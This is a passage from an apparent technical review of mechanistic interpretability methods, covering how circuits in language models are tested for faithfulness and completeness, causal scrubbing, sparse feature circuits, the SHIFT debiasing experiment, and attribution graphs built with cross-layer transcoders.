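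The disagreement about the mechanism is partly verbal. If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.1 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.1, a head contributes nothing in the untouched model and 0.1 at the neutral dose. Gong and colleagues would call it a dormant backup that the ablation recruits, while *Every Ablation Is a Dose* would call it a counterweight that the ablation releases, but both descriptions fit the same line. The law rules out a threshold, and Gong and colleagues' data also favour a gradual response. When they reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps, the average effect of ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. However, averaging over eight heads could hide thresholds at different points in different heads.

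The evidence so far doesn't establish that compensation is only released opposition. Gong and colleagues split the logit difference into the direct contributions of each group of heads. Removing the name movers took away 2.52. The contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. About half of the compensation therefore came from heads outside the backup group, whose combined contribution had opposed the right answer. Released opposition fits this half well, and head 10.7 is its most likely source. But the backups' combined contribution already favoured the right name before the ablation, and then increased. Calling that increase a release requires dividing their output into a helpful part and an opposing part, which the experiments so far haven't done.

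An experiment on single connections could separate them. A researcher would remove the name movers' signal only from the input to one later backup, such as 10.2, while the output and all other heads still received it. If 10.2 constantly opposes that signal, its contribution should rise immediately, even though the name movers are still working. If it doesn't rise, its growth after a full ablation must come from other heads or from the nonlinear layers that follow. Such indirect routes exist. The response of negative name mover 11.10 to the core was curved, but became nearly straight once the experimenters also controlled 10.7.

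The same experiment should lower the dose in steps of 0.1 and record each head's direct and total effects on the same prompts. Steps of 0.5 are too coarse to distinguish a straight line from a response that begins at, say, 0.8. If a backup head's response stayed flat over part of the range and then rose, that would be good evidence that some heads are recruited.

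## Testing whether a circuit alone preserves the behaviour

The usual way to test a proposed circuit is to ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. For the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, this means replacing the activity of 118 heads in one run. The backup heads contribute little while the name movers are intact, so a circuit that omits the backup heads can reproduce the model's behaviour and still miss part of the mechanism.

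### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022 and proposed three criteria. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference after mean-ablating everything outside the circuit $C$, and let $F(M)$ be that of the whole model. Faithfulness requires a small value of

$$|F(M) - F(C)|.$$

For their 26 heads the gap was 0.46, out of a full logit difference of 3.56.

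Now suppose that a model contains two separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$. Each can do the task alone, and the model scores 1 if at least one of them works and 0 otherwise. A researcher who has found only $C_1$ gets $F(C_1) = F(M) = 1$, which is perfect faithfulness, but has missed half of the mechanism. To catch such cases, completeness requires that for every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

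$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. Here $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the parts in $K$, and $M \setminus K$ is the model without them. If $K$ is the whole of $C_1$, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has $C_2$ and scores 1. The incompleteness score is therefore 1, the worst possible.

A circuit can also pass both tests because it includes too much, since the whole model is perfectly faithful and complete. Minimality requires that for every part $v$ of the circuit there is some set $K$ of other parts for which

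$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ protects redundant parts from looking useless. In the combined circuit $C_1 \cup C_2$, removing one part of $C_1$ does nothing while $C_2$ works. After removing $C_2$, the same removal lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the part counts as necessary.

The indirect object circuit did well on the easier versions of these tests. Its 26 heads have too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues first tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the incompleteness scores were small. They then built $K$ one head at a time, always adding the head that increased the score most, and found scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody had an explanation for them. The circuit therefore fails the definition of completeness, which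 requires a small score for every subset, although a search for high scores is bound to find some.

Removing the whole circuit from both sides is another such case. The circuit side then has every head ablated, while the model side keeps its other 118 heads. According to the figures in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, their logit differences are 4.75 − 3.68 = 1.07 apart, although those experiments ablated heads with counterfactual values instead of means.

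Faithfulness can't settle the matter, as a comparison with a smaller circuit shows. Wang and colleagues built one from 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out all the backup and negative name movers. Its reported faithfulness gap was 0.1, at least as good as the full circuit's. But when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the model did much better than the small circuit, so the circuit was missing parts of the model that help with the task. This is the same problem as in the two-circuit example, but in a real network. When they removed sets of heads found by the greedy search, the full and small circuits did about equally badly.

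All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but the test was easy to pass. The researchers chose a suitable $K$ for each head, and some heads passed while changing the logit difference by only 0.04, about 1% of its original value.

### Scoring circuits of many sizes

The raw gap is hard to compare between tasks, because a model with everything ablated may still score well above zero. Many papers therefore use a normalised score. If $m(\varnothing)$ is the score of the fully ablated model,

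$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the model scores 4, the fully ablated model scores 1 and the circuit scores 3.4. Then $f = 2.4/3 = 0.8$. Without subtracting the ablated model's score, the circuit would get 0.85, and an empty circuit would get 0.25 instead of 0. A circuit that scores 4.6 gets $3.6/3 = 1.2$. Values above 1 are common when a circuit omits parts that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers. Whether 1.2 is better than 1 depends on what the circuit will be used for.

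The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, keeps these two purposes apart. It also deals with another weakness of single scores, which is that a larger circuit usually finds it easier to be faithful. A method doesn't submit one circuit. It ranks the model's parts or connections by importance, and the benchmark keeps the top fraction $k$ for a series of sizes and computes $f(C_k)$ for each. It then combines the results in two ways:

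$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the model's own score, and zero is best. Here is how two invented methods would compare, with simple averages over four sizes in place of the integrals:

| Share of connections kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
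|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| Method B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Method A ranks helpful connections first and harmful ones last, so its circuits do the task better than the full model does. Method B includes harmful connections that have a strong effect, so its circuits behave more like the full model. Method A is more useful for finding which parts support an ability, and Method B for explaining what the model does, including its uncertainty. If a paper reports only how much performance a circuit recovers, readers can't tell which of these purposes it was meant for.

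The benchmark covers four tasks and five models. In the original comparison, attribution methods and mask optimisation did best at finding circuits. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate the effect of each connection without ablating it, while mask optimisation uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. In a competition on the benchmark later in 2025, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. They improved notably on the earlier results, mainly with ensembles, which combine several methods, and regularisation, which discourages a method from fitting noise. A second track tests methods for locating where a model stores a given variable. On this track, Mueller and colleagues found that methods trained with labels did best, and that the features of sparse autoencoders were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations.

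These results rank methods, but even the top-ranked method can produce incomplete circuits, because neither CPR nor CMD tests whether the circuit and the full model respond alike when the same parts of the circuit are removed from both.

### Statistical tests on six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduced statistical tests for deciding whether a circuit's score is good enough to believe in the circuit, and ran them on six well-known circuits. Two came from compiled Tracr models, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models: an induction circuit and the Python documentation circuit from small transformers, and the indirect object and "greater-than" circuits from GPT-2 small. In the greater-than task, the model has to predict a later end year for a war that began in, for example, 1732.

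Three of the tests are deliberately strict:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the other way round. Shi and colleagues allowed a deviation of 10 percentage points from one half.
- **Independence.** After ablating the circuit, the model's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's score on it. Any relation means that task information survives elsewhere.
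- **Minimality.** Removing a connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that is presumably irrelevant. To get examples of irrelevant connections, they added random paths to the circuit and then cut a connection from the added part.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
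| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The most concrete failures are on minimality. Shi and colleagues could cut about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with the earlier finding that all 26 heads passed, because that test removed heads instead of connections and allowed a favourable $K$ for each head.

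The equivalence test is a strange one, and I would not read much into a fail or a pass on it alone.

The equivalence test only counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model. It would pass a circuit that scored 2 points too high on half of the prompts and 2 points too low on the rest, but fail one that always scored 0.001 too low. The equivalence and independence tests also take as their null hypothesis that the circuit is ideal, so with too little data they tend to pass a bad circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens.

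They also ran two tests that are more lenient, comparing the circuit with 100 random ones. In the sufficiency test, the published circuits for indirect objects and greater-than were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The induction and Python circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing up to about 30%. If a circuit carries the behaviour, a random circuit should match it only when it happens to contain all of that circuit's connections, and a random 90% of the model's connections can easily leave out an important one.

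The other lenient test checks whether ablating the circuit does more harm than ablating a random circuit of the same size. It did in all four cases when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. When they could come from anywhere in the model, ablating the Python circuit no longer did clearly more harm. For the two GPT-2 circuits, ablating the entire model did less harm than ablating the circuit alone, just as ablating all 144 heads did less harm than ablating the 26. This effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to evaluate it.

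These circuits date from 2022 and 2023, and researchers found most of them by hand. They did much better than chance but fell well short of the ideal, which gives a fair idea of how good a respected circuit was at the time.

### Looking at the worst inputs

An average can also hide prompts on which the circuit fails badly. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such prompts for three of the same circuits. They took 1,000 clean and 1,000 counterfactual prompts for each task, ran the circuit on all million pairs with resample ablation, and recorded the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. A second experiment used only matched pairs, in which the counterfactual prompt keeps details such as the place and the object being given.

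| Circuit | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: worst | Mixed: mean | Mixed: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |

If the model gave its answer a probability of 1, a divergence of 8.83 nats would mean that the circuit gave that answer a probability of about 1 in 7,000. The prompts behind such figures look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house, and the text ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" and makes it nearly 700 times as probable as the next candidate.

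The greater-than circuit preserved the model's behaviour much better. Even on its ten worst mixed pairs, its top answer was the same as the model's. It diverged most from the model when the clean prompt allowed very few end years, as with a dispute that began in 1694, and the counterfactual prompt allowed almost any.

For indirect objects, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts mention a kiss or a necklace, and they suggest that parts outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only eight possible objects and a basketball appears as often as a kiss among the ten worst mixed pairs. The replacement values may also have caused some failures. In three of the five worst matched pairs listed, the random names in the counterfactual prompt happened to include the subject's name, in the same position as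 the right answer in the clean prompt, so the ablated heads could have supplied the wrong name themselves.

Whether the mixed pairs are a fair test is debatable. The researchers argue that changing the place or the object should make no difference, because the published explanation involves only names and repetition. That is a reasonable standard for the explanation, but less clearly for the circuit, whose discoverers never claimed that it includes everything that makes GPT-2 expect a name at all. On many of the worst mixed pairs, the circuit's top answer was "them", which fits the counterfactual sentence well. The matched pairs avoid this objection, but the circuit still does very badly on some of them.

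A sample of prompts can miss the worst case, but it can give a probable upper bound on a high percentile. For 1,049 independent prompts, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show that the value at the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. The guarantee doesn't cover the worst 1% of prompts, or prompts of a kind that the sample never included.

### Causal scrubbing

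The tests so far check only which parts belong to the circuit. A researcher who had the right heads but a completely wrong idea of what each one does would get the same result. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also tests the researcher's explanation of what those parts do. An explanation of a network implies which activations can be swapped for others without changing the behaviour, and the method makes all of those swaps at once.

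Take a model that closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The hypothesis might be that one neuron records the type of mark, one attention head carries this to the end of the string, and nothing else matters. For a prompt that opens with a double quotation mark, the test then works as follows:

1. Replace the neuron's activity with its activity on another randomly chosen prompt that also opens with a double mark.
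2. Do the same for the head, working backwards from the output, so that every part receives inputs that the hypothesis calls equivalent.
3. Replace the activity of everything else with its activity on random prompts, whatever marks they contain.
4. Repeat this for many prompts and compare the loss with that of the untouched model.

If the neuron also records whether the string is a file name, and the model uses that information, step 1 will scramble it and the loss will rise. Ordinary ablation of everything outside the circuit would not reveal this, because it does not ablate the neuron.

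Step 3 is stricter than mean ablation too. Suppose a part outside the circuit is at 0 on every prompt in the task but at 10 on half of all other text, and later layers respond to it only above 8. Its mean over all text is 5, so mean ablation has no effect. A randomly drawn value will be 10 half of the time and disturb the output. The circuit works only while that part stays low, and the hypothesis does not include this condition.

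Redwood Research used the method to refine its account of induction in a small language model, and of how another small model decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. A good score is informative only if the hypothesis is specific enough to allow some swaps. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters allows none, so it passes automatically. Like any test based on average loss, the method can also miss swaps that help on some prompts and hurt on others.

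### Training models to have small circuits

Circuits in ordinary models may fail these tests because the models spread each computation over too many parts. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by training transformers in which nearly all weights are zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

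Researchers tested sparse and dense models on 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible completions. For each task, they trained a mask to select which neurons and channels to keep, with a penalty on the number kept, and mean-ablated everything else. The target was a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right completion. At that target, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall training loss.

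The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single marks. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The four main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, of which this task uses 9. By contrast, the main channels in a circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have 1,217 more.

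When the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit, the model reached the target loss, but this was guaranteed because they chose the circuit to meet that target. Ablating the circuit instead made performance collapse, which is more informative. Together these results show that the circuit is sufficient for the task under mean ablation and that the model has no adequate substitute for it.

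These results are weaker evidence of how closely the circuit follows the model. The pruning rewards low loss on the task, which in the 2025 benchmark's terms measures performance rather than distance from the model. After pruning, Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift the circuit's logits to improve the fit, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. A circuit could therefore reach the target loss while being more or less confident than the model on particular prompts.

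Predictions about the intact model give better evidence. The bracket circuit measures the depth of nesting by averaging a bracket detector over all the preceding text. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should have the opposite effect. Both happened in the unpruned model, where nothing had been ablated, so ablation artefacts can't explain them. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so they may use a similar method.

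The researchers acknowledge that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing. Its first condition is that values with the same meaning should be interchangeable. To approximate this, they forced every node to take one of only two values. Performance survived on some tasks but not others, partly because some nodes carry information in their exact strength, as the one that measures nesting depth does. The second condition is that irrelevant nodes can take any value they have in training. The researchers used only the mean, and early experiments suggested that the behaviour would be much less likely to survive random values. The replication of their work also raises doubts about how faithful such circuits are, and several different circuits may pass the same test.

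Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of this gap comes from immature software and part from hardware, because current chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly but can't fetch scattered ones efficiently. Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but a worse training loss. Making the network larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect to train or fully explain a frontier model in this way.

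It is still unclear how much studying a sparse model helps explain the dense models people use. In a first attempt to find out, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense model with four layers, with learned translations between the two models' activations at every layer. They then changed the sparse channel that records the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit on a second task, choosing between a colon and a new line, had a weaker effect. Two edits in a very small model are weak evidence that the sparse circuit describes the dense one, and an edit can succeed even if the two models don't share a mechanism.

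## Editing groups of features and the pathways between them

Gao and colleagues got small circuits by training a new kind of model. Researchers who want to explain an existing dense model can instead use a dictionary to find features in it, then edit those features. Heads and neurons often serve several purposes, so ablating one may remove more than the experimenter intended. A feature edit is meant to change one property at a time, although overlap between features can still cause side effects.

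### Changing chosen features and leaving the rest

A sparse autoencoder splits the activation $x$ at one place in the model into

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon,$$

where $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant. The last term, $\epsilon$, is the reconstruction error, which is everything the autoencoder failed to reproduce. To edit a set of features $S$, the experimenter reads their activities, multiplies each by a chosen factor $c_i$, and adds the resulting change to the original activation:

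$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in S} (c_i - 1)\, f_i v_i.$$

Multiplying a feature's activity by 0 ablates the feature, by 2 doubles it, and by −1 reverses it. Multiplication does nothing to an inactive feature, so to switch one on, the experimenter has to set its activity directly, for example to its value on another prompt.

Suppose $x = (3, 1)$ and two features point along $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ with activities 2 and 1. With no constant term, the reconstruction is $(2.6, 0.8)$ and the error is $(0.4, 0.2)$. Ablating the first feature while keeping the error gives $(1, 1)$, which differs from $x$ only by that feature's contribution. Dropping the error as well would give $(0.6, 0.8)$, and dropping it would change the activation even if no feature were edited. Keeping the error therefore prevents the dictionary's inaccuracies from being counted as effects of the edit. However, the error may contain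 information about the property under study that the edit leaves in place.

### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) build circuits from such features. They treat every feature activity and error term as a node in the model's computation. They then score each node by how much a measure $m$ changes when they replace the node's value with its value from a counterfactual prompt. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", $m$ could be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".

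There are too many features to test one by one, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(a) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} \times (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every node at once. It fails where the response is far from a straight line. If $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$ and $a$ goes from 0 to 3, the true effect is 2, but the gradient at $a = 0$ is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they average the gradient over ten points between the two values. In the example, the slope is 1 at seven of the ten points and 0 at the others, so the estimate is $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$.

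The score for a connection from node $u$ to node $d$ multiplies two gradients, holding constant everything between the nodes:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \times \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \times (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

The circuit consists of the nodes and connections whose average score, whether positive or negative, exceeds a threshold in size. Each score estimates the effect of one node or connection on its own, so two features that can compensate for each other may both fall below the threshold.

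Marks and colleagues tested the circuits on four kinds of subject–verb agreement, in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In one kind, the model should prefer "does" to "do" after prompts like "The athlete that the managers like". They mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and computed the normalised faithfulness score. Feature circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma explained most of the models' performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes to explain half of it.

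The researchers point out that this comparison favours the features, because an error node contains a whole vector while a neuron contains only one number. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The test also excludes the first third of each circuit, where features respond to particular words, and those words differ between the prompts used to find the circuit and those used to test it.

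Their completeness test is narrower than the one Wang and colleagues used. They ablate the circuit and check whether the rest of the model can still do the task, but they don't try subsets of the circuit. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated performance, even with all the error terms left in place.

Marks and colleagues raised the threshold to get circuits small enough to read. The circuits for agreement across a relative clause then had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, but each had a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means it covered about a fifth of the behaviour. In both models, they found two feature pathways. In one, features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural directly promote the matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the end of the clause help carry that information forward to the verb.

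### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used feature circuits to change what a classifier relies on. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations to tell professors from nurses, using professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could do equally well by learning gender or profession.

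Their method, SHIFT, starts by finding the classifier's feature circuit, which had 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. A person then inspects the text that activates each feature and the words it promotes, and decides whether the feature is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant, some because they promoted language associated with women, and set them all to zero together. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same one-sided data.

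They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender columns show how often the output matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
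| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

The profession and gender figures can be combined to calculate accuracy separately for people who fit the training pattern and people who don't. The original Pythia classifier was right for about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses. SHIFT changed these to about 93% and 85%. In Gemma, it lowered accuracy on the first group from almost 100% to about 78% and raised accuracy on the second from 36% to 75%, so it removed some useful information along with the gender information.

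Retraining restored Gemma's accuracy without making the classifier rely on gender again. This is the most impressive result in the table, because gender still predicted every label in the training data and the classifier could have used any trace of it that remained. It doesn't prove that the gender information was gone, since profession may have become the easier signal to learn.

The random control is weak because most features are inactive on any given text, so ablating random ones usually changes nothing. The comparison with the features that labelled, balanced data identified as most responsible for the gender bias is also less informative than it looks, because the two selections had to overlap heavily. SHIFT matched that selection on profession accuracy in Pythia (88.5% for both) and came close in Gemma (76.0% against 80.8%), which the researchers take as evidence that the person chose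 nearly the best features. In Pythia, both selections took 55 features from the same 67, so they must share at least 43. In Gemma, they must share at least 40 of 43.

The experiment nevertheless shows that a person can find and remove an unwanted signal without labelled data that separates it from the wanted one. The researchers couldn't do this with neurons, because almost none were interpretable. Even when they used balanced data to choose which neurons to ablate, the predictions of Pythia's classifier still matched gender 73.2% of the time.

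### Replacing every MLP with features

To trace how features connect across a whole model, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but contributes to the reconstructed output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k.$$

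Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ contains the feature activities, and $\hat y^\ell$ approximates the MLP's output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the pathways. When the same information is amplified over many layers, ordinary transcoders need a separate feature at each one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read but may misrepresent the model. The ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer version hides.

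The replacement model is the original model with every MLP's output replaced by the transcoder's. Ameisen and colleagues built one with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model. On prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, the two models agreed on the most likely next token only 50% of the time, since reconstruction errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

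### Attribution graphs and supernodes

To study one prompt more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the original model's run, and at each layer and token they add the difference between the true MLP output and its reconstruction. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. As in the method of Dunefsky and colleagues, a feature's contribution is its activation times a connection strength. Here, that strength is the sum over all direct routes between the two features, including those through attention heads. An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt, with nodes for the input tokens, active features, reconstruction errors and possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Removing the least influential nodes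 typically makes the graph ten times smaller and lowers the share of behaviour it explains by about 20%.

The researchers then group features with similar roles into supernodes. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters on this prompt, so they form one supernode. In the simplified graph, the supernodes for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for their own initial, and those features promote "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues grouped the features by hand because no automatic method worked well enough, and they acknowledge that the grouping is somewhat subjective.

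Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why a head attends where it does. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show how the model found that word by matching "Aunt", the central step in induction.

### Why an exact match proves little

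The local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original on its prompt. This follows from how it is built. At the first MLP, both models receive the same input, and the corrected output is

$$\hat y + (y - \hat y) = y.$$

The next layer therefore also receives the same input in both models, and the argument repeats up to the final logits.

This argument holds however good the transcoder is. Suppose the real computation is $y = x^2$ and the prompt sets $x = 2$, so $y = 4$. One transcoder computes $3x = 6$ and gets a correction of −2. Another always outputs 0 and gets a correction of 4. Both now match the original exactly, although the second has learned nothing. If a perturbation raises $x$ to 3, the original gives 9, the first replacement gives 7 and the second still gives 4.

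Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. I think this comparison is too generous, because even a first-order Taylor approximation matches the function's slope and value at that point, while the corrections guarantee only a matching value. To find out whether the graph describes the original model, researchers have to change something and see whether both respond the same way.

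### Perturbing features in the original model

In these tests, Ameisen and colleagues usually multiply all the features in a supernode by −1. They do this in the original model because an experiment on the replacement model could only confirm that model's own structure. Each feature writes to many layers, and a change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3, so adding the feature's vector at every layer could count its effect twice. To avoid this, they use constrained patching, in which they calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let the later MLPs respond. Attention patterns also stay fixed, so the test can't detect effects that work by changing them.

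One test used the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph contained one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6 of 36, the last-digit pathway weakened, the size pathway remained mostly intact, and the model answered 98. This fits the two-pathway account, since 9 + 9 ends in 8 and the tens digit stayed the same. Reversing the features for the 9 of 59 should then have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact numbers. The selective effect is better evidence, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to weaken one pathway and leave the other mostly intact.

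If feature A connects directly to feature B, reversing A changes B almost automatically, because the connection strength comes from the same vectors that the experimenter adds. A successful prediction is therefore more informative when it is about how the change in B affects C and then the output.

For a broader check, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the activity of later features changed. The sizes of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. This is respectable, but the comparison uses absolute values, so it doesn't test whether the graph correctly predicts which features rise and which fall. Direct connections probably also account for some of the agreement.

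They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way and compared how their activations changed. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over subsequent layers, and were greater in the size of the changes than in their direction. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful by this measure. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well without capturing the right mechanism. Methods that decompose the model's own weights are designed to avoid this problem.

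The individual case studies are weaker tests than these averages, because the researchers had some freedom in choosing the intervention. They tried several ranges of layers, reported the one that lowered the right answer's logit most, and chose the strengths partly by trial. In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" supernode had only a minor effect, which became visible when they multiplied by −5. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that stronger edits are necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism. That is plausible, but stronger edits also move the model further from its normal states. The tests support the broad pathways but are much weaker evidence about individual connections or the size of their effects.

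### Steering two competing circuits

Other groups can now run such experiments on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the release of *circuit-tracer*, a library that produces attribution graphs and lets users set transcoder features to any value and observe the output. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, used this library to study small models they trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English in the training data ranged from 20% to 90%.

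One prompt was *The opposite of "men" is "*, translated into each language. The models often failed outside English, and the graphs suggested that two circuits were competing. One contains features related to both men and women and promotes the right answer, while the other copies "men" from the prompt. In the model trained on 90% English, the features related to both men and women were missing from the Arabic graph.

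To test this account, Harrasse and colleagues added a vector to the residual stream for each group:

$$v_{\text{int}} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} v(f_i).$$

Here $v(f_i)$ is the vector that feature $f_i$ writes, and $\alpha$ is the strength. They used a positive $\alpha$ for the reasoning circuit and a negative one for the copying circuit, so the altered stream is

$$h' = h + \alpha_R \sum_{i \in R} v(f_i) + \alpha_C \sum_{j \in C} v(f_j).$$

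Unlike the edits described above, this formula doesn't include the features' activities on the prompt. It can therefore add features that were inactive, and it gives every feature in a group the same coefficient.

The researchers searched for the most effective values of $\alpha_R$ from 1 to 30 and of $\alpha_C$ from −30 to −1. They report that this corrected the answer in every failed example. The result shows that the vectors can push the model towards the right word, but because the researchers chose the values for their effect, it is much weaker evidence that the two circuits normally compete.

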